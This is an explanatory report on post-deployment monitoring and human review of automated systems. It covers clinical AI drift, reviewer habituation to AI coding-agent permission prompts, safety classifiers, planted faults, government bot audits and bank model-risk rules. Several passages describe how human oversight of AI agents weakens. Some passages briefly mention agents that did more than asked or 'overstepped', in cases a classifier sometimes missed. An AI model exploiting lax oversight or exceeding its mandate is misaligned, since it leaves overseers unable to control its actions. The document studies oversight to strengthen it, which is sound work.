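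Some warning signs don't depend on outcomes. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse in periods when more of a model's inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. Changes in patients' age and other demographics were much more weakly correlated with calibration. These are correlations across only four models, but missing inputs are easy to count, and a hospital could track them on a control chart from the first day. The count won't reveal a change in what an input means, however. If the laboratory adopts a new testing method that gives higher readings, the count will stay the same because every value will still arrive complete and on time.

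Outcomes can also mislead reviewers when the model works. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating, and nurses respond by treating them early, which prevents half of the 30 expected cases. Only 15 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on these results, the new version will give similar patients lower scores, nurses will treat fewer of them early, and more will deteriorate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found this kind of feedback and a way of monitoring that allows for it. At a minimum, a reviewer needs to know which patients received extra treatment because of their score.

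### Whether monitoring works

Performance does not always decline. El Arab and colleagues searched for studies of clinical AI after its development, and 18 of the 628 they screened qualified. In one, a blood-culture model's performance stayed stable although the conditions around it changed. Doctors did not see the model's output, so their responses could not have distorted the result. In another, calibration worsened while discrimination held fairly steady, which agrees with most of Kopanitsa's results. El Arab and colleagues caution that direct evidence from live use is limited and is skewed towards radiology and high-income countries.

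There is even less evidence on whether monitoring tools catch the problems they are meant to catch. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026), a review covering many industries, examined 94 sources, 57 of them from outside academic publishing. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. The lack of evaluation was especially clear for generative AI, where much of the evidence consists of vendors' claims.

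These figures make the hospital survey less reassuring, because a hospital could truthfully report that it monitors all its models while relying on software that may work well but that nobody has shown to detect a real fault. Naveed and colleagues also found that tools mostly automate the detection of problems and leave much of the investigation and response to people. In Oregon, detecting suspicious changes was easier than investigating them, and nine of the 21 remained unexplained after a long investigation. There is also little evidence about the last step, fixing the problem. Al Wahsh and colleagues say that their method improved Mayo's alerts, but they don't report override rates after the changes.

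A hospital can test its monitoring software with fairly little effort by replaying old data with a fault added. Staff could take last year's log for an alert, delete every entry from 1 March onwards that depends on one drug code, and count the days until the software flags the change. They could do the same for a prediction model by blanking out one of its inputs. If the software takes three months to flag a fault that could hurt a patient within a week, the hospital needs tighter limits or a direct test of the alert.

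## Keeping reviewers attentive

Monitoring software can flag a suspicious change within a day, but a person still has to examine it. That person can finish the review on time, complete the whole form and still miss the fault. Carelessness is only partly to blame. People are also more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, and they check a machine less when it usually works.

### Rare faults

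In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for target objects in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff reproduced this result and then qualified it in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Their 20 participants each looked for a tool among other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

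| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many participants had evidently seen the rare tool but answered "absent" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity would affect radiologists much, since they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. They knew that session was an experiment, so rarity might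 not be the only cause of the difference, though people would normally take more care with what they believe are real patients.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more willing to answer that nothing was there, especially if they learned after each answer whether it was right, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the average effect is probably too high. The findings still suggest that training reviewers to recognise faults won't be enough if they don't expect to find any.

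### Reliable automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seems to be working. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

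After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. But when watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. An owner who checks an AI agent's logs between other jobs is closer to the first situation, and so is likely to find more in an hour set aside for the logs than in the same hour spread over a busy week. The experiment can't show what happens over months, though.

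### Approval as a habit

AI coding agents provide unusually good data on repeated approval because the software records every decision. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

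Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code could also explain the change. Reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would receive more approvals and fewer comments, and all four of the main agents received updates in 2025. The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Still, Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and without one nobody can tell how much of the change was a mistake.

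The evidence from permission prompts is clearer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless, and the rise could come from a different mix of users or commands. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

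To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are reasons to expect real users to do better than the testers, who had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The testers who got through 50 prompts might also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic filter. But even if real users were five times as likely to refuse, they would still approve about a third of such commands.

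Some prompts don't give even an attentive reviewer enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 reports involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script would do.

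There is much less evidence on managers who recertify permissions. In the case study described earlier, they revoked very few. Experts estimated that almost one permission in four was excessive, and if that is right, a lack of permissions to revoke is unlikely to be the reason. Managers may have approved permissions out of habit, because they didn't understand the permission names, or because they feared interrupting someone's work. Measuring how long they spend on reviews would help to distinguish these explanations. A manager who approves 200 permissions in five minutes has spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each and can't have considered them, whereas one who spends an hour and still revokes nothing may need better descriptions.

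### Anthropic's figures on experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

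These figures could mean that oversight weakens. In twice as many sessions, nobody checks an action before it happens, and an agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can stop it. Anthropic instead thinks users change how they oversee Claude, from approving each step to letting it work and intervening when needed. New users rarely have to interrupt, because they can reject an action when asked to approve it.

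The rise in interruptions only modestly supports Anthropic's reading, because many interruptions have little to do with catching harm. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. If they do, interruptions could nearly double while the share of mistakes caught falls. Suppose 10% of new users' turns go wrong and 20% of experienced users' turns do. Even if every interruption were a response to a mistake, new users would stop 50% of the mistakes (5 out of 10) and experienced users 45% (9 out of 20).

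The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions is a heavy user, and might have trusted the agent more from the start.

A better study would follow the same users on tasks of similar difficulty and record what share of harmful actions they stopped before any damage, and how long they took to react. If oversight is weakening, users should stop a smaller share and react more slowly, but if they are only changing how they supervise, the share should hold steady or rise. Anthropic later reported figures on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode has a filter that blocks dangerous actions, so the difference is weak evidence of how closely users were watching.

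### Approving steps and reviewing the system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which stops or corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks to redesign or retrain the system. Approving or interrupting an agent's actions is real-time oversight and does not amount to a post-deployment review.

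Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve each refund, and the clerk approves 1,000 in a month. Each one looks reasonable, but someone reviewing them together might notice that the agent refunds every customer who complains twice. The clerk's approvals would not be evidence that anyone had considered whether the agent should keep handling refunds. Step-by-step approval can also miss an agent gradually taking on more work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions.

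The evidence on prompts applies only partly to later reviews. A reviewer who spends a day on one system is unlikely to press the wrong key in a hurry. But after years of finding no problems, that reviewer could still come to expect none, as seems to have happened to the radiologists.

### Fewer and better-chosen items

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It gives the hypothetical example of a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but approves the three-hundredth without thinking.

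A sandbox saves reviewers' attention by letting the agent act freely in a closed-off area, where it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, which would reduce 300 requests to 48. Reviewers can also save attention by approving a plan instead of each step.

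A third approach is to let a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, decide which ones need attention. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the one used at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and explains why to the agent, which can often find a safer way without asking the user. About 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 4% and 40% figures have different denominators, so they don't show a tenfold improvement, and Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier lets through. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands that its testers saw, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

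A filter also makes faults less rare among the requests a reviewer reads. Suppose 10 of 3,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 dangerous requests and about 30 harmless ones. The reviewer would read 39 requests instead of 3,000, and almost one in four would be dangerous instead of one in 300. If the reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous requests the filter flags, the filter and reviewer together stop about seven of the ten. At the rate in Anthropic's test, a person reading all 3,000 would stop one or two.

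When a filter flags requests for human review, reviewers don't see the dangerous requests it misses. Checking a random 1% of the unflagged requests would have only a 1% chance of finding any particular one, so staff should also test the filter with dangerous requests of their own. Without these tests, people will come to rely on the filter and stop checking it, as they do with other reliable machines.

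### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. Neither tests whether it works, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. If one person answers 200 prompts and catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 and 5% afterwards, the average is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%. If four people answer 50 each and each starts fresh, they would catch 17%. That is about double the rate, but five in six dangerous commands would still get through, so rotation can't replace cutting the number of prompts.

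Rotation probably helps more with periodic reviews, where the same person can overlook the same thing every year. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, together they miss only 9%. The gain is smaller if they use the same checklist, and a new reviewer needs time to learn the system.

Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. How long a run should be to prompt one depends on the normal approval rate. At 42%, the rate in the last tenth of their reviewers' work, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. At 97%, a run of 100 has almost a 5% chance of happening, so it is little evidence of inattention.

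### Planting faults

A planted fault is a known error added to the material under review to test whether the reviewer finds it. Many countries require planted faults in airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted a fake.

Planting faults can also make people more alert. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people looking for rare letters found 75.6% of them when the task included extra planted ones, compared with 68.0% without. But the planted faults have to resemble the real ones. When every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other target letter. A reviewer who keeps finding planted duplicate payments may therefore be no better at noticing an unnecessary permission.

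Results from other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried in earlier work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planting cases may still be useful for measurement, because it is one of the few ways to learn what reviewers miss.

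The measurement needs more planted faults than people might expect. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of faults, the chance of catching all of *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Planted faults, all caught | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
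| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 planted faults has missed 10% of them, but their true miss rate could be as high as 24%. These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, and only if reviewers can't tell when they are being tested.

Thirty planted faults are easy to reach with permission prompts but not with annual reviews. A team that carries out 90 reviews a year could plant a fault in every third one and pool the results, though these would describe the team as a whole rather than any one person. The planted faults must also be harmless if reviewers miss them. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so nothing dangerous ran when they approved the command. For a permission review, staff can add a false line to the manager's list without granting the permission.

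## Checking that required reviews take place: the record of software bots

Planted faults can test a review only if someone carries out the review. Some organizations require reviews that never happen, and the best-documented case is the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited the agency's oversight of its software bots and found that the agency had met none of its own three monitoring requirements.

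### How a new screen breaks a bot

A developer builds a software bot by recording or writing out a clerk's steps once: copy the order number from the email, switch to the accounting screen, click the "Amount" box, type the figure, press "Save". The bot then repeats these steps for every order. It might find each box and button by a label, a window title or a position on the screen. *UFO2* (2025), a paper that proposes a replacement for such tools, explains that commercial bots rely heavily on these surface cues and get little information about what the application is doing.

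A change that a clerk would barely notice can therefore make a bot fail. If an update renames "Save" to "Submit", a bot that searches for "Save" finds nothing and stops, and somebody will probably notice the backlog. It is worse if the update puts a new "Discount" box where "Amount" used to be. A bot that clicks by position will type the amount into the discount box, and if the application accepts the number, the bot will repeat the mistake on every order without an error message. Bots that read text from an image of the screen can also misread it. ISACA's *Key Considerations for Robotic Process Automation*, guidance from an association of IT auditors, warns that misreading a single character, such as a decimal point, may have grave financial consequences.

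*Theorising Robotic Process Automation as Socio-Technical Change* (Doolin, Techatassanasoontorn and colleagues, 2025) follows a university's first bot, which checked school leavers' applications and prepared provisional offers. New releases of the student records system sometimes removed or changed screen elements the bot relied on, and staff had to process applications by hand until the developer fixed the bot. The project team asked for advance notice of new releases, which would serve as a trigger for review. The team also wanted to test the bot earlier in the release process, but the university couldn't afford the third software licence this required. The tool's reporting module also cost extra, so staff tracked the bot's work through the traces it left in the student records, but these traces lacked detail and accuracy. The IT manager considered the pilot a success, although it saved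 less time than expected.

It is much less clear how often bots break. Doolin and colleagues repeat a 2017 figure from the consultancy EY that 30–50% of bot implementations fail, but this is weak evidence because EY sells advice on such projects and the figure covers failed implementations, not working bots that later break. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a literature review, found that studies seldom mentioned negative effects or limitations. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) repeats a claim from earlier work that organizations very often spend more time maintaining bots than automating other processes. It proposes finding troublesome bots by how much their processing time varies from case to case, much as hospitals can chart their alerts. This might catch a bot that keeps stalling, but not one that types into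 the wrong box at its usual speed.

For *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues interviewed professionals about the drawbacks of using bots in accounting. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they found that people can easily introduce bots without adequate oversight and that organizations frequently underestimate the cost of maintaining them. Employees may also forget how to do the task by hand, which makes reviews less effective because someone who no longer knows how to process an order will struggle to see that the bot is doing it wrong. The interviews can't show how common these problems are.

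### Three checks that GSA never carried out

GSA started its bot programme in 2018, and by December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) compared the programme's practice with the agency's March 2020 policy, which required three kinds of check.

| Required check | Purpose | What the auditors found |
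|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than authorized | The programme never developed the ability to do this |
| Weekly log reviews by custodians, the staff who run the bots | Find errors in a bot's logic or processing | Custodians never had access to the logs |
| Annual review of each bot's security controls and activities | Decide whether to approve the bot for continued use | The programme did not complete these reviews |

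The custodians couldn't have done the weekly reviews, no matter how conscientious they were. Any custodian who tried to open a log during the almost three years the policy was in force would have discovered the problem, so either nobody tried or nobody acted on the complaint.

GSA can't easily blame inexperience. It set up a government-wide group in 2019 to help other agencies run bots, and the group's June 2020 guide recommended robust monitoring to catch errors.

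Programme managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. On February 14, 2023, four months after the audit began, GSA issued a new version that dropped all three checks. The agency's chief information security officer approved it.

The managers may have been right that weekly reviews were unrealistic. Reviewing 119 bots every week would mean 6,188 reviews a year, which would take about 1,550 hours at 15 minutes each, or three-quarters of one full-time job. But annual reviews of the same bots would average only two or three a week for the whole agency, which seems manageable. GSA could have kept the annual reviews and limited the weekly ones to bots that handled payments or personal data.

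Dropping the requirement also hid the problem. Under the old policy, every bot that had run for more than a year without a review was overdue for one. After the change, these bots no longer counted as overdue even though nobody had reviewed them, so a manager who tracked only overdue reviews would have seen the number fall to zero.

GSA responded that its policy updates "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". The auditors replied that, as they pointed out the failures, GSA had eliminated requirements without first assessing what the programme needed. In some cases, they wrote, managers "chose to weaken controls rather than ensure that existing controls were followed".

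GSA apparently never got these checks going, so strictly speaking, it had little review from the start rather than reviews that decayed, though the rule itself weakened over time.

### Security plans and access to retired bots

The auditors also looked at system security plans, the documents that describe how an agency protects each of its IT systems. GSA's policy required each plan to list the bots that used the system and the data they moved. The auditors chose 20 of the 119 active bots and read the plans for the 16 systems those 20 bots used. GSA had not updated any of the 16 plans as the policy required. Seven did not mention bots, and ten did not list and authorize the non-human accounts that bots used.

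GSA again responded first by changing the rule, turning the required updates into "suggested actions". The security manager for the bot systems said staff should update the plans at their own discretion. GSA later promised to restore the requirement.

The auditors picked the 20 bots by judgment, not at random, so they caution that the results cannot be generalized to all 21 systems that bots used. This makes little difference here, because even if the other five plans were perfect, 16 out of 21, or 76%, would still have failed. It doesn't affect the findings on monitoring, which concerned the whole programme, or those on retired bots, because the auditors examined all 24.

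GSA had assigned 56 custodians to the retired bots, and 55 of them kept their access for more than 14 days after their bot was retired. More than four months after retirement, two could still use a bot that handled social security numbers. Seven kept access to a bot with similar data for almost ten months. Eight custodians still had access at the time of the audit, and GSA removed it promptly when the auditors pointed this out. The programme's director said GSA had never removed the access of any of the 13 developers who built the retired bots. The director explained that nobody setting up the programme had considered how to retire a bot.

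GSA objected to the 14-day test because its policy only requires someone to *notify* the account managers within 14 days. The audit describes the rule the same way, so closing an account on day 20 might not have broken any deadline, and the auditors' reply did not settle the point. The figure of 55 out of 56 is therefore better evidence of slow removal than of broken rules. But the notification deadline doesn't justify a ten-month delay or explain why the developers kept their access.

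In June 2023 GSA set a 30-day limit for removing custodians' access, but the limit did not cover developers. The auditors reported a risk of exposure but no misuse of the leftover access.

### The savings audit and the 2026 follow-up

GSA had given more attention to reporting what its bots saved. It said in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 bots let it reclaim over 240,000 work hours a year. In November 2023 GSA OIG found that the agency lacked evidence for this claim, because it had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots and had not tracked what each bot cost.

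GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action on the savings audit and needed to do nothing more. The auditors met managers, examined documents and did what they call "limited testing". The review covered only that audit, so it is not evidence that anyone now reviews the bots' behaviour.

An undated list from GSA OIG shows four of the seven recommendations from the 2024 security audit as still open. GSA has yet to satisfy the auditors that it has reassessed its monitoring rules, created a way to enforce its bot policy, and rechecked its existing security plans, which are the subject of two of the four. The three recommendations no longer on the list were to add a requirement or set up a procedure. An agency can often show that it has done this by producing a document, whereas enforcing a policy or rechecking old plans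 takes continuing work. If GSA closed those three mainly by producing documents, their closure is little evidence that staff follow the new procedures.

### Similar failures at two other agencies

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a much smaller programme with similar problems. Its policy required it to assess its bots every year and decide whether to rework or retire them. HUD OIG's *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) found that the office in charge neither did these assessments nor monitored the bots' logs. The bot system could store all the logs centrally, but HUD had not used this feature. Neither HUD officials nor the contractor that ran the system knew that the logs were missing.

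HUD reported 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. The evaluators asked the offices that were supposed to be using them and could confirm only seven, with savings of about 1,015 hours. Two others had been abandoned before going into use, three were finished but unused, and two were parts of a process that the users counted as a single bot. The office in charge didn't know about the two abandoned bots, or that another was running in an area meant only for testing.

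An annual assessment would probably have exposed these errors, but it would also have halved the number of bots that HUD could report. A programme that advertises its savings therefore has a reason not to check its bots carefully, though HUD OIG blames weak controls and a shortage of staff. HUD had assigned only two employees to manage the bots, and both had other duties.

HUD's guidelines for developers described "privilege creep", in which people keep access they no longer need, but included no procedure for finding and removing such access. One employee who had received access to test a bot still had it more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project. An undated list from HUD OIG shows all four of its recommendations as open, including those on monitoring logs and reviewing access.

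The US tax agency, the IRS, introduced its first bot in May 2019 to check whether contractors were eligible for government work. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) found that by July 2020 the bot programme still had no approved charter, operating model or management plan. The management plan should have explained how the agency would monitor and control the programme. Because the IRS had fewer rules than GSA, an auditor who counted only broken rules could have rated it higher.

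Inspectors general generally look where they expect problems, and GSA OIG chose its audit because of the risks that bots pose, so these three programmes are not a random sample. The audits show that agencies with written policies can leave required reviews undone for years, but they don't show how common this is among organizations.

### How to audit a review programme

An internal auditor can use much the same methods to check any organization's reviews of bots, prediction models or AI agents. The auditor should not work for the team that runs the systems.

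1. Take the list of systems and test it. Compare it with software licences and login records, and ask the supposed users whether they still use each system. Include retired systems, since their accounts may still be open.
2. Choose a random sample, or check everything if the list is short. If 12 of 119 bots have had no review, a random sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of missing all 12. With a sample of 30, the chance falls to 2.5%. The auditor can add systems that look especially risky, but should report those results separately.
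3. Ask for a dated record of each review. It should name the reviewer, the material examined and the decision. Compare the date with something the reviewer can't edit, such as the system's own record of who opened the logs that day.
4. Confirm that the reviewers had access. Ask a reviewer to open the logs from their usual account while the auditor watches, and check that the logs cover the whole period under review. At GSA this would have shown within minutes that custodians couldn't do the weekly reviews.
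5. Collect every version of the rule and compare them. Test each review against the version in force at the time. GSA OIG tested the programme against the 2020 policy even though GSA had replaced it during the audit.

For every requirement the organization has dropped or softened, the auditor should find out who decided this, when, on what evidence, and what replaced it. There may be good reasons for the change. US bank guidance no longer calls for annual model reviews, and Utah planned from the start to reduce physicians' checks of AI prescriptions. Longer intervals between reviews could also be justified if thorough reviews of unchanged bots found no problems, but GSA had no completed annual reviews to show whether they were worth doing.

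The auditor should then report compliance with both the old rule and the new one. Otherwise, an organization can improve its figures by requiring less.

Audits can lapse too. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a Partnership for Public Service study that found the average inspector general's office at a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. With fewer auditors, it makes sense to start by checking reviewers' access to the logs, because that takes the least work of the five steps to check.

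## Legal duties to review and how they are enforced

GSA was able to drop its bot reviews because it had written the requirement itself. An organization can't cancel a duty that a law or regulator imposes, but lawmakers and regulators can loosen the duty or fail to check whether anyone complies.

### From yearly to flexible review at US banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and spot fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was the main US text on checking these models for 15 years. Banks were supposed to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. Validation here means testing a model's design and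 results, generally by people who neither built it nor use it.

A yearly review could therefore conclude that an earlier validation was still good enough. Some people evidently read the text more strictly. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC corrected misinterpretations by confirming that small banks did not need to validate their models every year.

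The 2011 text also gave a reason to keep checking models that seem fine. When the economy is doing well, risk estimates can become too optimistic, and recent data may not show how a model would behave under stress. For example, a lending model may have performed well for five years only because there was no recession in that time.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the frequency of validation varies with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of its data and "other practical constraints". The guidance sets no maximum interval between validations. A bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

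The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they kept their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Under the old text, an examiner who found that nobody had reviewed a credit model for three years could point to the missed annual reviews. The examiner now has to argue that the neglect itself was unsafe, which is much harder to do before the model has caused a loss.

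The new definition of a model covers prediction models but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so most scripts, macros and software bots are not covered. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### The regulators' reasons and the critics' answer

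*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law, and many people considered it overly prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman made a similar complaint in a May 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, saying that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose. The American Bankers Association thanked the agencies for "practical and actionable updates", its ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

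For generative and agentic AI, the agencies' stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, which might soon be out of date, but rapid change is also a reason to review a system more often. The agencies could have asked for regular reviews without specifying the tests.

Critics accept that the old framework fitted AI agents badly. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to remove it but created a risk by not replacing it. The old framework gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, but agents often work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread through several systems before anyone notices. The piece also predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test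 and monitor their agents. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to manage AI risks even without definitive guidance.

The footnote that excludes AI agents still leaves banks with some responsibility, because it says their own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. This helps at a bank with a strong risk department, but it adds very little if the bank's managers would rather not look for problems.

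Some politicians want stricter supervision. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies on agentic AI.

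In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments but imposes no rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out. The agencies were still planning the request on July 9, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and do not appear to have published it by early December.

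OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. Its full text (OCC, 2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

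This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it creates no duty to review. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. A bank "may" reassess an agent when the agent changes materially, and may base how often it checks the agent on how fast the agent changes and whether it relies on a model that a supplier continuously updates. An examiner can ask when someone last reviewed an agent, but a bank that has never reviewed it has not broken any rule in the framework.

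The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published a guide to inspecting AI. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results with the date of the audit, and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

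The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, dividing the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination case. The audit doesn't check whether the people the tool selects turn out to be good at the job, and its figures can be out of date for months if the supplier changes the tool between audits.

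For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for published audits and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the 95% of employers without a published audit report had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Some employers may not have used any such tool.

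The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers had a duty to publish. If half of them used a covered tool, about 9% of those complied (18 out of 195). If only 5% did, about 90% complied (18 out of 20). Outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody outside the employers has a list of who uses these tools. This is the coverage problem described earlier, with employers missing instead of scripts.

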